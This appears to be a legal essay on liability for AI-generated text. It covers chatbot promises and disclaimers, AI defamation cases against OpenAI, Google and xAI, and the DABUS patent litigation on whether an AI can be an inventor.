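The court first asked whether anyone had promised the money. An AI system is not a person in Chinese law, so it cannot make a binding declaration itself. Nor can it act as the company's agent, representative or messenger. The company had not used the model to express an intention to pay, and nothing it had done showed that it was willing to be bound by whatever the model generated. The court also held that ordinary social attitudes and business practice did not yet give Liang a reasonable basis for trusting a randomly generated promise.

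Only part of this reasoning would apply to an online shop. Courts elsewhere have long accepted that software can make a company's contracts, even though it is not a person, because the company set it up to do so. The company's own conduct therefore matters most. A shop that uses an AI system to quote prices has shown that it will stand by ordinary quotations. This company, however, had offered an assistant that answers questions and had never suggested that it paid compensation through the chat window.

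Liang also argued that the false answer had wronged him. The court applied ordinary fault-based liability rather than the strict liability that Chinese law imposes for defective products, because it regarded the assistant as a service. It reasoned that a general assistant has no single purpose for an inspector to test it against, that its information is not usually dangerous in itself, and that its provider cannot adequately foresee or control what it generates. The court also thought that strict liability might hold back the industry.

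It then divided the provider's duty of care into three parts. The provider must strictly screen out content that the law forbids. Cheng Xiao, a law professor at Tsinghua University, explains in the newspaper that only the result counts here, so a provider is at fault whenever its system generates illegal material. For accuracy, the provider need only use the industry's usual technical measures, such as having the system retrieve relevant documents before it answers. Between these two is a duty to warn. The provider must tell users in prominent notices that answers may be wrong, and when a question concerns something as serious as personal safety, it must give a specific warning at that moment.

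The company met the standard. According to Zhejiang Fazhi Bao (2026), it used retrieval and had put notices on the welcome page, in the user agreement and in the chat interface, where the text told users that the content was for reference only and that they should check it carefully. Liang also failed to prove loss or causation. He said the answer had made him miss the chance to apply, but he brought no evidence, and the court found that the answer had not materially affected his decision. Neither side appealed.

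Liang proved no loss, so he would have failed even if the court had taken a harsher view of the provider. The case is therefore good evidence of how Chinese judges define a provider's duties, but much weaker evidence of how they would treat someone harmed by a false answer. CTILS adds that the court expected more of services in fields such as healthcare and psychological counselling.

### Whose voice the customer hears

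The Hangzhou judges thought that a provider cannot adequately foresee or control what its model generates, while the Hamm judges pointed to a filter that had solved the problem. Both may be right on their facts. A clinic's chatbot deals with one business, so a manager could quickly list the dozen facts that matter most to patients, but nobody could do that for an assistant that takes questions on every subject.

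A company's chatbot also differs from a general assistant in who seems to be speaking. Air Canada's chatbot appeared under the airline's name on its website and described the airline's own policy. No one was better placed than the airline to know whether the answer was true, and a customer would naturally take it as the airline's word. When a general assistant describes a college campus, a sensible user does not assume that the company behind it has first-hand knowledge of the campus. Both may use the same language model, so the difference comes from how a business presents the software.

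Some questions put to a general assistant are closer to *Moffatt*, such as how to cancel a subscription or whether the company gives refunds. The company knows the answers, and the user has good reason to believe what the assistant says. The promise to Liang was of this type because it concerned the provider's own money, yet the Hangzhou court refused to protect his trust in it. That seems fair for a very large sum that the model offered during a quarrel about a campus. The refusal would be much less convincing if the assistant had offered to refund one month's fee and the user had kept the subscription because of it.

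### Warnings and disclaimers

A company can rely on a disclaimer as a contract term that excludes liability, or it can argue that nobody who had read the warning would reasonably have relied on the chatbot's answer. In English law the argument about reliance goes back to *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (House of Lords, 1963), which established that a careless statement can create liability for financial loss. The claimant still lost, because the bank had given its careless reference "without responsibility".

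Air Canada said that terms in its *tariff*, the airline's conditions of carriage, protected it. It did not provide the relevant pages, and Rivers held that it had not proved the defence. Low asked whether such a clause would be enforceable against a consumer in Canada. The airline does not seem to have relied on any warning about the chatbot itself, though Sookman points out that companies commonly disclaim AI errors in their terms of service. A disclaimer that appears only in the terms may also reach the customer too late or go unread, like the conditions on the ticket in *Thornton*.

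In Hangzhou the notices helped the company prove it had taken care. In a comment on the case, Xiao Wan, who heads a division of that court, urged the public to treat generative AI as an aid to writing and looking things up, never as an authority. Aesthetify, which had no notice to rely on, similarly argued that people know chatbots make mistakes and check the answers. The Hamm judges knew of no general experience to support this. They thought many consumers place particular trust in a computer's answer because they see machines as less fallible than people, and added that Aesthetify would hardly have installed a chatbot if its customers distrusted chatbots.

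So a company cannot safely assume that customers are sceptical, and has to warn them. It is unclear how much a warning on a customer-service page would achieve. A notice that answers may contain errors might defeat a claim over a strange answer or a large sum. But it fits poorly with a chatbot meant to spare customers from searching the website, and a judge who reasoned like Rivers would ask why they should still have to search it.

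### When the chatbot bargains

Apart from the Hangzhou case, no court appears to have decided in 2025 or 2026 whether a company must keep a promise that its chatbot made. Such disputes tend to end before they reach a judge. In Toronto, a BMW dealership's chatbot offered a customer named Giacomelli $27,162.79 for a used car. The sales manager said an employee's miscommunication had led the system to confuse the amount the customer still owed with the amount the dealership would pay. The Drive (2026) reports that the dealership honoured the offer after CBC News contacted it. Some websites have wrongly described this outcome as a legal ruling.

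A British shop's customer-service chatbot raised a discount to 80% and generated a coupon code. The customer paid a deposit on a large order and wrote the code in the comments, but the owner refunded the deposit and cancelled the order. *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, a post from a law journal at Syracuse University, uses the incident to argue that a business should stand behind what its chatbot tells customers. The argument rests on apparent authority, because a business that presents a chatbot as its customer service leads people to believe that the chatbot may speak for it.

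Under the usual American rule, a program cannot be an agent, so apparent authority fits only by analogy. A court can reach the same result by treating the chatbot's offer as the shop's own, as the Tenth Circuit did with State Farm's computer. The customer would then have a contract unless the law of mistake undid it, which depends on what the customer knew. A shopper who receives 10% off has no reason to suspect a mistake, but one who has pushed a chatbot to 80% off probably does, much like the buyers in *Digilandmall* who saw that the printers were too cheap. The Toronto customer was somewhere between them, because a generous price for a used car does not look like a fault.

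### A letter without a decision

Proving that nobody meant what the software wrote does not usually free a company from being bound by it, but that argument worked for the Australian tax office in a case about a template letter. Joseph Pintarich owed A$1,156,787.72, including about A$335,000 in interest, which his accountant asked the office to cancel. Pintarich told an officer, Ian Celantano, that he wanted the arrangement in writing for his bank. Celantano entered some details into a computer template for bulk letters and did not read the letter before it went out.

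In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a Federal Court of Australia case, the tax office had sent Pintarich a letter in which it thanked him for his promise to pay and then wrote, "We agree to accept a lump sum payment of $839,115.43". The letter described this "payout figure" as including an estimated amount of interest. Pintarich relied on the letter, borrowed the money and paid on time. The office then told him that it had meant only the tax itself and was still considering the interest. Celantano, a tax officer, testified that the sentence about interest should not have been there and that he could not explain how it got in.

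All three appeal judges read the letter as Pintarich had, but two of them, Moshinsky and Derrington, held that the office had not cancelled the interest. AUSPUBLAW's *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018) sets out their test, under which a valid decision needs both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward act that expresses it. Celantano had reached no conclusion about the interest, and wrongly thought he had no power to cancel so much. The majority admitted that the outcome might seem unfair, but thought such a mix-up was unlikely to happen often.

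Justice Kerr dissented. He would have asked whether the officer was doing his normal job and whether the world at large would take the letter for a decision. If Celantano had dictated a letter and signed it without noticing a typist's error, nobody would deny that he had made a decision. Kerr thought it would undermine administrative law if officials could disown a letter because its words did not match their thoughts. He also doubted that the problem would stay rare, since departments already made bulk decisions by computer, and he warned that the legal idea of a decision "cannot be static". Taken literally, the majority's test would mean that a fully automated system never makes a decision unless a statute provides otherwise, as some Australian statutes do. However, the majority accepted that their test might not suit every issue.

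The test concerned a statutory power, which only an official who has considered the matter can use. Contract law has no such requirement, and negligence depends on whether the company took reasonable care, so it does not help an airline to prove that no manager decided to allow refunds after travel. At the appeal hearing, the judges asked whether Pintarich wanted to argue that the letter had made a contract, or that the office was *estopped*, meaning that it could not go back on a statement he had acted on. He did, but all three judges held that it was too late, because the office might have called different evidence if he had raised these arguments at the trial.

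## When AI text defames someone, what did the company know?

The passenger in *Moffatt* was a customer of Air Canada, which knew its own fare rules. *Defamation*, the publication of a false statement that damages someone's reputation, usually concerns a stranger. The people who run a chatbot or search engine may never have heard of a person its answer links to a crime, and none of them reads the answer before the user does.

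American law makes this awkward because a defamation claimant has to prove fault. A private person must generally show that the publisher was negligent. Since *New York Times v Sullivan* (1964), public officials have had to prove *actual malice*, meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The Supreme Court later extended this requirement to other public figures. If the publisher is an organisation, the claimant has to show this knowledge or recklessness in the people responsible for the publication. In *Sullivan*, the newspaper's own files contained articles that contradicted an advertisement it had printed, but the Supreme Court held that this did not prove the newspaper knew the advertisement was false. By the same reasoning, correct information somewhere in a model's training data would not show that anyone at the developer knew an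 output was wrong.

German courts have started by asking whether the statement is the defendant's own. If it is, they can order the defendant to stop making it without finding that anyone knew it was false or was careless.

### The lawsuit that ChatGPT could not open

Mark Walters is an American radio host who campaigns for gun rights. On 3 May 2023 Fred Riehl, a journalist, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. Riehl sat on its board, and Walters was one of its media spokesmen. According to the ABA Journal, an American lawyers' magazine, ChatGPT first replied that it could not open the link Riehl had given it. After further requests it generated a summary falsely stating that Walters had been accused of embezzling the foundation's money. Riehl found within about an hour and a half that this was untrue and never published it. Walters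 sued OpenAI, and Judge Cason of the Georgia Superior Court ruled for the company on 19 May 2025 without a trial.

Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, gives three independent reasons why the claim failed. They concern what the words meant to their reader, whether OpenAI was at fault, and the harm to Walters.

Judge Cason held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the output as a statement of fact. Riehl knew from experience that ChatGPT could invent things, he had seen OpenAI's warnings, and the lawsuit was filed after the model's training data ended. He also admitted that he had not believed the claim, according to the law firm Loeb & Loeb's note *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025). Because the finding depends on Riehl being unusually well informed, it would probably not protect a company whose chatbot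 gave the same answer to a sponsor deciding whether to keep advertising on Walters's programme.

Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent to release a system that it knew would invent statements. The judge rejected this argument because it would make developers of large language models answer for every false output, however much care they took. "That is not a negligence standard", she wrote, in a passage Goldman quotes in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*. Her reasoning would apply to any claimant. Walters also lost on negligence because he had no evidence of what a reasonable publisher would have done or how OpenAI had fallen short. Another claimant could supply that evidence through an expert witness. Goldman, a law professor who thought the lawsuit hopeless, notes that a company as large as OpenAI in effect sets the industry standard against which a court would measure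 it.

The judge also found no actual malice. She treated Walters as a public figure because his programme reaches about 1.2 million people every quarter-hour. OpenAI's expert testified that the company's efforts to prevent such errors led the industry, and Walters did not try to rebut him. There was no evidence that "anyone at OpenAI had any way of knowing" that this output would probably be false. None of this depends on Riehl, so the finding would stand even if many people had read the summary and believed it. It would be much weaker if someone had already complained to OpenAI about the same falsehood.

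The finding on damages is the one a future plaintiff could most easily avoid. Walters conceded that he had suffered no loss. He could not recover punitive damages because he had not asked OpenAI for a retraction. Presumed damages, which need no proof of loss, required him to show actual malice because the subject was a matter of public concern.

Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, says it has both the readers and the losses that Walters lacked. Its staff noticed cancelled contracts in late 2024, according to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*. Former customers told them that Google searches had turned up a settlement with the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices. No government had ever sued the company. It sued Google in state court in March 2025 and put its losses at more than $24 million. Google tried to move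 the case to federal court, but a federal judge sent it back because Google had acted too late, as Mealey's *Google's Removal Of AI Defamation Case Untimely, Judge Says* (2026) reported in January. No court appears to have ruled on fault yet. If the judge treats the contractor as a private claimant, it will have to prove only negligence, but it will still need the evidence about precautions that Walters never produced.

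### Is it reckless to publish what nobody has read?

Walters also argued that OpenAI was reckless about each fabrication because it knew that ChatGPT fabricated things and released it anyway. That argument would have made every developer's general knowledge count against it. His lawyers' brief, quoted on the American legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, relied on a remark by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he probably trusted ChatGPT's answers "the least of anybody on Earth".

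According to AEI, a Washington think tank, OpenAI argued that Walters could not show that any employee had known of the summary when Riehl read it, let alone thought it probably false. The company added that its warnings showed care, which is the opposite of recklessness.

OpenAI's warnings are good evidence that it tried to prevent harm, and equally good evidence that it expected some of its outputs to be false. But OpenAI has the better argument on actual malice, which concerns the particular statement. If a model invents an allegation in one of every hundred answers about living people, its developer can be certain that false allegations are reaching users and still have no reason to think that any given answer is *probably* false. Similarly, American courts do not call an editor who knows that one article in a hundred contains an error reckless about all hundred.

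The argument from design is much stronger for a narrower class of outputs, such as summaries of documents the model cannot open. ChatGPT could not open Riehl's link, and its data ended before the lawsuit began, so almost anything specific in a summary was bound to be made up. If a developer's tests had shown that its model regularly made up the contents of documents it could not open, the staff who saw those tests would have known that such a summary was probably false before anyone requested one. The majority in *Quoine* accepted that a programmer can know in advance of a type of mistake. No American court appears to have applied similar reasoning to AI text, and Walters offered no evidence of such test results.

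If a court took OpenAI's position to its limit, the result would be uncomfortable, because a publisher whose staff read its articles could be reckless towards public figures, while one that automated everything could not be until somebody complained. American law partly addresses this. In *Harte-Hanks v Connaughton* (1989), the Supreme Court held that deliberately avoiding the truth can support a finding of actual malice, although a mere failure to investigate cannot. Under that rule, a company that suppressed its own test results would be at risk, but one that only published millions of unread answers, as every chatbot company does, probably would not be. A public figure suing the second company would have to find some other way to show that a person knew.

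### Whose statement is it?

In Germany, two regional courts have ordered companies to stop making false AI-generated statements, and neither had to find that anyone at the company knew of them. On 23 September 2025 the Hamburg regional court ruled against xAI over its chatbot Grok, which replies to users from its own account on the social network X (LG Hamburg 2025). In August a Grok reply had included the campaigning association Campact in a list of German organisations that supposedly depended on state money, with a "high share" coming from federal funds. Campact denied receiving any such money, directly or indirectly. The judges said that users would not discount a statement merely because an AI system had produced it, and would if anything give Grok's statements extra weight because its output described them as fact-based. They found that xAI had adopted the replies as its own by presenting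 them on its account.

That order is weak authority. The court issued it as an interim measure without a hearing, and xAI had offered nothing to show that the claim was true. The discussion of AI takes up three short paragraphs.

Google fought its case, and the judgment against it is much more detailed. On 28 May 2026 LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, granted an interim injunction to two related publishers of books and magazines. In January somebody had searched for the name of their online shop together with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete suggested. An AI Overview, a summary that Google's AI system writes in answer to a search, appeared above the ordinary links. It began with "Yes", described the business as known for dubious practices and linked the publishers to other companies with a bad reputation. It also listed signs of the supposed scam, such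 as luring customers into unwanted subscriptions, and advised readers what to do.

The first source it cited was a law firm's warning about a different business. The warning did not mention the publishers, and none of the linked pages connected them with the other companies.

Google argued that it was only a search engine showing other people's information. German law gives search engines considerable protection on that basis. In 2018 the Federal Court of Justice held that they need act only after a specific notice of an obvious violation, because they cannot investigate everything on the web and nobody could use the internet without them. The Munich judges thought neither reason covered an AI Overview, because people can find their way around the web with links alone and Google can compare a summary with its source pages without contacting anyone. They considered the summary Google's own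 statement because it had its own wording and structure and, above all, contained claims that the sources did not. Google had introduced the system and only Google could influence its algorithms, so it had to answer for the results and could not use the protection that the European Union's Digital Services Act gives to companies hosting other people's content.

American law has a similar protection in Section 230, a 1996 provision that shields websites from liability for what others post. In *Can AI Libel You?*, Volokh and Bambauer argue that it does not cover text an AI system generates. Google did not rely on Section 230 when it asked a Delaware court to dismiss the defamation claim described below.

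In Munich, Google also said that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The judges replied that a publisher remains liable for a false statement even if readers could disprove it with more research. German courts already apply this rule when people read only a newspaper's front page. The overview made sense on its own, and nothing in it suggested that it might be unreliable. The judges added that the feature would be of little use if everyone had to check all the links anyway. This reasoning is also a problem for companies that put disclaimers on their customer-service chatbots.

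The Munich ruling is close to the opposite of the Georgia ruling on meaning, and the facts explain part of the difference. Riehl had warnings and inside knowledge that someone checking whether a shop is honest would lack. The rest of the difference comes from what each court had to decide. The Munich publishers wanted an order against repetition, for which German law requires no fault. For damages they would have had to prove intent or negligence, and the judgment does not address whether they could. It does identify a precaution, comparing a summary with its own sources before publishing it, which a claimant like Wolf River could argue a reasonable company would take.

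The Munich judges considered whether a person had held the view in the AI text only when they weighed free speech. They classed the remark about dubious practices as an opinion, which German law protects generously. But they said that an algorithm had produced it and that it did not express any person's conviction, so Google's interest in publishing it was mainly commercial. The remark also rested on false facts, and the judges decided that the publishers' reputation outweighed Google's interest. The fact that no person had held the view counted against Google, although it had helped OpenAI in the Georgia case.

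The injunction covers most of what the publishers asked for, and Google must pay 80% of the court costs. The judges refused two requests, one because the publishers had not shown that an alleged link with a debt collector was untrue. When the ruling became public in June, Google said it would appeal, as Connor reported for Deutsche Welle, so the decision is not final.

### After the complaint

An American public figure can overcome a company's argument that nobody there knew a statement was false by notifying the company. Once someone there has read a letter identifying the false statement, the dispute moves on to what the company did next.

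A complaint about an error is stronger evidence of knowledge against a chatbot's operator than against a newspaper. If an editor learns of an error only after the paper is printed, that doesn't show what the editor thought at the time of printing, just as the morning email in *Quoine* came too late to show what B2C2 knew when the contracts formed. A chatbot publishes a new statement each time it answers, so what its operator learns on Monday is evidence of what the operator knew when the chatbot answered on Tuesday.

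Robby Starbuck, an American filmmaker and activist, is relying on this in a claim against Google. He says that he complained on X in December 2023 that Google's chatbot Bard was linking him to a white supremacist. A Google employee tried to help, but in February 2024 she wrote that she had failed and had resigned. Letters from Starbuck's lawyers reached Google's legal department on 31 July and 12 August 2025. His complaint lists 22 false statements that Google's AI tools generated between 14 August and 17 October that year, including accusations of rape and a conviction for assault. Four times the output placed him at the US Capitol riot of 6 January 2021. Google does not contend that any of these statements are true.

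In *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Judge Adams (2026) refused on 24 July 2026 to dismiss the claim. At this stage a Delaware judge accepts the claimant's allegations and asks only whether success is conceivable, so the ruling decides very little about what happened. Google had assumed, for the motion, that AI output can be defamatory. The judge put off deciding the effect of Google's disclaimers because she had no evidence of what they were or who had seen them. She distinguished *Walters* because it was decided after both sides had gathered evidence, and pointed out that Delaware, unlike the Georgia court, does not require proof that a reader believed the statement.

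On actual malice, she reasoned that the letters might have identified the same 22 statements and reached the people responsible for policing the output, and that those people might have done nothing when they could have acted. If Starbuck proves all of that, he will have shown knowledge in the ordinary sense, without needing a theory of what a machine knows.

His other evidence is much weaker. He says that Google's AI admitted to a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people like him and to having given false information about him to 2,843,917 users. Google replied that he could not call the system a habitual liar and then rely on its confession. The judge declined to rule the confession out before the parties exchanged evidence. It seems unlikely to survive that exchange, since a language model can generate an admission as easily as an accusation.

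The letters raise two harder problems. The first is whose knowledge counts. Google objected that the letters went to its lawyers and not to its engineers. Judge Adams was not convinced that the legal department fell outside the group responsible, since running such tools is "certainly a team effort", but she left the point for later. If the lawyers knew the statements were false but could not change the system, and the engineers could change it but had never seen the letters, a court will have to decide whether to combine the lawyers' knowledge with the engineers' control. *Sullivan* suggests that it should not, because the newspaper in that case did not "know" what was in its own files. A company could then protect itself by keeping complaints away from its engineers, unless the court treated that arrangement as deliberate avoidance.

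The second problem is that the falsehoods keep changing. If the August letter said that Starbuck was not at the Capitol, the later outputs placing him there are his clearest case. But one of the October outputs described him shooting a man in the leg, and it's possible that nobody at Google had seen that story before a user did. Starbuck would have to argue that if a company knows its system invents crimes about a named man, that knowledge is enough to cover the next invented crime. This is a better argument than Walters made because it concerns similar falsehoods about one person instead of errors in general. The remedy is also narrower, since Google could have stopped the system from answering questions about him while it looked for the cause.

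Even a failed attempt to fix the problem would probably defeat a finding of actual malice, given how much weight Judge Cason placed on OpenAI's efforts, but it might not prevent a German injunction. The Munich publishers complained to Google by letter and email on 2 February 2026. Google replied that it could not handle complaints at that email address and directed them to an online form. They used the form, but eight days after the first letter a search still produced much the same text. Google later told the court that the overview had changed, and the newer version included a warning not to confuse the publishers with the dubious company. The judges still granted the injunction because Google had not given a binding promise with a penalty attached, and its algorithms might generate the old claims again.

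## Why could the machine DABUS not be an inventor, and why did its owner get nothing?

Stephen Thaler, an American technologist, said that his AI system DABUS had devised two inventions with no human inventor, and he asked patent offices around the world to grant him the patents because he owned the machine. South Africa's office granted one without examining who the inventor was. Elsewhere the claim eventually failed, although courts in Germany and Switzerland have let Thaler name himself as the inventor.

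A *patent* lets its owner stop others from making or using an invention, normally for up to 20 years, in return for publishing how it works. The right to a patent belongs to the inventor or to someone who acquired it from the inventor, such as an employer. Thaler therefore had to persuade the courts either that DABUS was an inventor or that he could get the patents without an inventor.

### What Thaler told the patent office

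In October and November 2018 Thaler filed two patent applications with the UK Intellectual Property Office, one for a food or drink container and one for a light beacon that attracts attention in an emergency. He stated on the forms that he was not the inventor. This is fairly common, since employers often apply for patents on their employees' inventions, and the office then asks who the inventor was and how the applicant acquired the right to the patent. Thaler answered that the inventor was DABUS, short for Device for the Autonomous Bootstrapping of Unified Sentience, and that he had acquired the right by owning the machine.

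Thaler's statement in the High Court's *Stephen Thaler v The Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks* (2025) explains why he thought no human qualified as the inventor. He accepted that a person might count as the inventor of something a machine produced if they had written a program to solve a particular problem, chosen its data skilfully, or spotted that its output was inventive. But he said nobody had done any of this with DABUS, because he had not created it to solve a particular problem, it had received only general training in the field, and the machine itself had identified the ideas as new and important.

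Nobody in Britain has tested Thaler's claim that DABUS made the inventions. The patent office has no power to investigate an applicant's factual claims, so it assumed that Thaler's were true, and each court did the same. In the UK Supreme Court's *Thaler v Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks* (2023), Lord Kitchin, writing for all five judges, stressed that whether DABUS had created anything had "never been investigated". The decision is therefore not evidence that a machine has invented something. He also said that the outcome might well have been different if Thaler had claimed that he was the inventor and had used DABUS as a highly sophisticated tool.

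Thaler had a reason not to say that he was the inventor and had used DABUS as a tool. He and his collaborators were bringing test cases to establish that AI systems can invent and that their owners can have the patents, and saying so would have established neither.

### Why owning the machine was not enough

Britain's Patents Act 1977 defines the inventor as "the actual deviser of the invention". The Supreme Court held that this means a natural person, that is, a human being. Lord Kitchin relied on the ordinary meaning of the words and on the rest of the Act, which gives inventors a right to be named on the patent and some protection if someone they confided in publishes the idea. In a 2007 case about a disputed patent, Lord Hoffmann had already described the inventor as the natural person who came up with the inventive concept. Every judge who heard the British litigation agreed that DABUS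 was not an inventor.

Thaler could not claim the patents for himself either. Under section 7 of the Act, a patent may go to the inventor, to someone who was already entitled to the invention when it was made, or to a successor of either, "and to no other person". A drug company that patents its chemist's discovery uses the second route, because another section gives employers the inventions that employees make in the course of their duties. Each route requires an inventor, and with DABUS there was no inventor, so nobody had a right that could pass to Thaler.

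Thaler tried to get round this with the doctrine of *accession*, under which the owner of a thing owns what it produces, as a farmer who owns a cow owns her calf. He argued that he had designed DABUS to make inventions, so inventions were its expected product, and that he had been the first to possess them. Lord Kitchin replied that accession concerns new physical property produced by existing physical property, whereas DABUS had produced concepts for devices and descriptions of how to make them. He saw "no principled basis" for extending the doctrine to these.

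A calf needs an owner because two farmers cannot both raise it, but any number of people can use an idea at once. An idea therefore does not need an owner, and nobody has exclusive use of it unless the law creates that right. Lord Kitchin did not put it this way, but he said that the only right in question was the one the Act confers, a right to apply for a patent.

Because Thaler named no person as inventor and showed no valid way of acquiring the right to the patents, his applications counted as withdrawn under section 13 of the Act.

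In the Court of Appeal in 2021, Lord Justice Birss would have let Thaler's applications go ahead. He agreed that a machine could not be an inventor, but he said an applicant has only to identify whom he *believes* the inventor to be. Thaler had answered honestly, and Birss thought it was not the office's job to decide at that stage whether his claim was good. The Chartered Institute of Patent Attorneys supported this reasoning in the Supreme Court. Lord Kitchin accepted that the office should not check plausible statements, but he thought it could reject one that was legally impossible on its face.

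### Naming himself instead

Two days after the Supreme Court's judgment, Thaler filed a new form in a related application and named himself as the inventor. The papers he attached still stated that DABUS had conceived the inventions on its own and that he was not an inventor "under traditional criteria". In September 2025 Michael Tappin, the deputy High Court judge who heard the case, held that the new statement was "obviously defective". Thaler said the Supreme Court had changed his understanding of the law, but Tappin answered that it had not changed the law on what makes a human being an inventor.

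Thaler also complained that he was being penalised for his honesty, and he had good evidence. At the Supreme Court hearing, Lord Kitchin asked what would have happened if Thaler had named himself as the inventor from the start. The patent office's barrister replied that nothing would have happened, because the office never checks whether the named person is really the inventor. Tappin agreed that an applicant who kept quiet about the machine would have met no objection. He suggested that a rule requiring applicants to disclose AI-generated inventions might be worth considering, but said that this was not a matter for him.

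He also declined to say how much a person must contribute to count as the inventor of something an AI system generated. Thaler had proposed several grounds, including training the system, causing it to generate the invention, owning it, or being the first person to see the value of its output. British courts have ruled out ownership but have not decided on the others. Tappin refused permission to appeal in November 2025, and the Court of Appeal does not appear to have ruled since.

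### The same machine in other countries

In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), the Federal Circuit ruled that DABUS could not be an inventor because the U.S. patent statute describes inventors as "individuals", a word that ordinarily means human beings. The judges saw "no ambiguity", according to Alston & Bird's *Patent Case Summaries August 10, 2022* (2022), and the U.S. Supreme Court declined to review the decision in April 2023. The European Patent Office had dismissed Thaler's appeal in December 2021.

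Thaler won once in court, in July 2021, when Justice Beach of the Federal Court of Australia held that an AI system could be an inventor. He reasoned that "inventor", like "dishwasher", can describe a thing as easily as a person, and he thought that Thaler could derive title from owning and controlling DABUS. A similar argument about ownership later failed in London. The Full Federal Court overturned the ruling in 2022, as IPKat's *No take-backs for Thaler on AI inventorship claim* (2025) recounts, and Australia's highest court declined to hear the case. The judges there were less willing than Lord Kitchin to accept Thaler's version of the facts, according to *UKSC rejects Thaler and DABUS* (2023) on the Australian law blog IPwars.

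The South African patent, also from July 2021, names DABUS as the inventor, but the patent office there does not examine inventorship, so nobody considered whether naming it was right.

Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled on 11 June 2024 that the applicant must name a natural person as the inventor. Unlike the British judges, it accepted Thaler as that person, together with a statement that he had prompted or caused DABUS to generate the invention. It rejected another version, in which he was the inventor but DABUS had "created" the invention, because that wording cast doubt on whether he was the inventor. An applicant in Germany can therefore disclose the use of AI, provided the description still presents a human as the inventor.

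On 26 June 2025 the Swiss Federal Administrative Court refused to register DABUS as the inventor, but held that a person who contributes substantially to the AI system's data processing, recognises the result as a patentable invention and applies for a patent qualifies as the inventor. The court's media release, *Artificial Intelligence is not an inventor* (2025), adds that the Swiss patent office must resume its examination with the applicant as the inventor. According to Tappin's summary of the ruling, the judges found that Thaler had influenced DABUS enough by supplying data and training, and had recognised its output as an invention.

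The British and Swiss judges considered the same man and the same machine. The British judges had to accept Thaler's own statement that he had contributed nothing inventive. The Swiss judges held that much the same activities, building and training the system and then applying for a patent, were enough to make him the inventor. Whether an invention "has no human inventor" may therefore depend less on how autonomous the machine was than on how much credit a court gives the people around it. Tappin thought the foreign rulings interesting but noted that they were made under different legislation. A British court could still adopt a similar standard if the applicant had not denied being the inventor.

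Japan's Intellectual Property High Court (2025) took the stricter view on 30 January 2025. Thaler had named the inventor on the form as "DABUS, the artificial intelligence that autonomously made the present invention", and had refused to replace this with a person's name. The judges noted that the Patent Act requires the inventor's *shimei*, a human being's full name, but lets a patent's owner give a *meishō*, an organisation's name, instead. Thaler argued that the Act could not be read to exclude AI because legislators had never considered AI when they passed it. The judges answered that only the Act creates the right to a patent, and it creates none for an invention without a human inventor. Japan's Supreme Court dismissed his final appeal on 4 March 2026, according to a note from SOFTIC, a Japanese software foundation.

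### Conception, and people who invent with AI

Few applicants will name a machine as inventor now. The more practical problem concerns people who use AI heavily and name themselves. In American law, the inventor is the person who *conceived* the invention. Courts describe conception as the formation in the inventor's mind of "a definite and permanent idea of the complete and operative invention", wording that goes back to an 1890 treatise. The inventor must have more than a goal or a research plan: they need a particular solution in mind, clear enough that someone with ordinary skill could make it work without extensive research. Making it work is a separate step, called *reduction to practice*.

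The American patent office applied this to AI in its *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025), which took effect that November. The office treats AI systems as instruments, like laboratory equipment or a research database, even when they generate ideas, because inventors have always been free to use other people's ideas and help. When one person works with an AI system, the only question is whether that person conceived the invention in the traditional sense.

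This replaced guidance from February 2024, in which the office had applied the *Pannu* factors, a test for joint inventors named after a 1998 case, to people who used AI. Under that test, each inventor must make a significant contribution to the whole. Squire Patton Boggs' *New Inventorship Guidance on AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) describes the earlier approach. The office now says that the test compares humans with one another, so it does not apply when only one human was involved. If three researchers use an AI system together, the office still uses the factors to decide which of them are inventors, and the AI system does not affect the comparison.

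Suppose a chemist thinks that a particular change to a known drug will make it last longer in the body, and she uses an AI system to check the idea and plan the synthesis. She conceived the new compound. Now suppose she starts with only a goal, asks the system for a molecule that blocks a certain enzyme, and gets a structure that works. She then has the complete idea in her mind, in the sense that she can describe the molecule exactly and any competent chemist could make it from her description. But if a colleague had given her the same structure, nobody would call her its inventor, because she would have learned the idea, not formed it.

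The guidance leaves the second case open. The comparison with laboratory equipment suggests that the system is only a tool, like a microscope, and that the chemist may be the inventor of whatever she finds with it. But the definition of conception suggests that the solution must form in a human mind, in which case the molecule may have no inventor and she could not patent it. She would have a much better claim if she had narrowed the search, rejected bad candidates or altered the final structure.

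The office will rarely have to choose, because it presumes that the people named on the form are the inventors. The question is more likely to arise years later, when the owner sues a competitor, who then challenges the patent. In *Fortress Iron v Digger* (April 2026), the Federal Circuit upheld a ruling that patents were invalid because they left out a coinventor and the owner could not meet the statutory conditions for correcting the mistake, according to IPWatchdog's *Federal Circuit Upholds District Court’s View That Omission of Coinventor Invalidates Patent* (2026). *Who Invented That?* (2026), a note from the law firm Crowell & Moring, warns patent owners who use AI to take the case seriously. If a court found that the only person named on a patent had conceived nothing, the owner would be worse off than Fortress, because there would be no correct name to add. The chemist's saved exchanges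 with the AI system would probably be the main evidence for both sides.

The guidance also limits how a foreign patent filing like the South African one can be used in the United States. An applicant who files abroad first can normally ask the American office to use the earlier filing date for the American application, which matters if a rival files in between. The office will refuse if the foreign application names an AI tool as the sole inventor.

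Thaler lost a parallel argument about copyright. He applied to register a picture with his software as its author, and the US Copyright Office refused in 2022. A trial judge upheld the refusal in 2023, calling human authorship a "bedrock requirement", and an appeals court agreed in 2025, according to Holland & Knight (2026). The Supreme Court declined to review the case, *Thaler v Perlmutter*, on 2 March 2026, which ended it (Mills, 2026).

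### Responsible for the machine but not entitled through it

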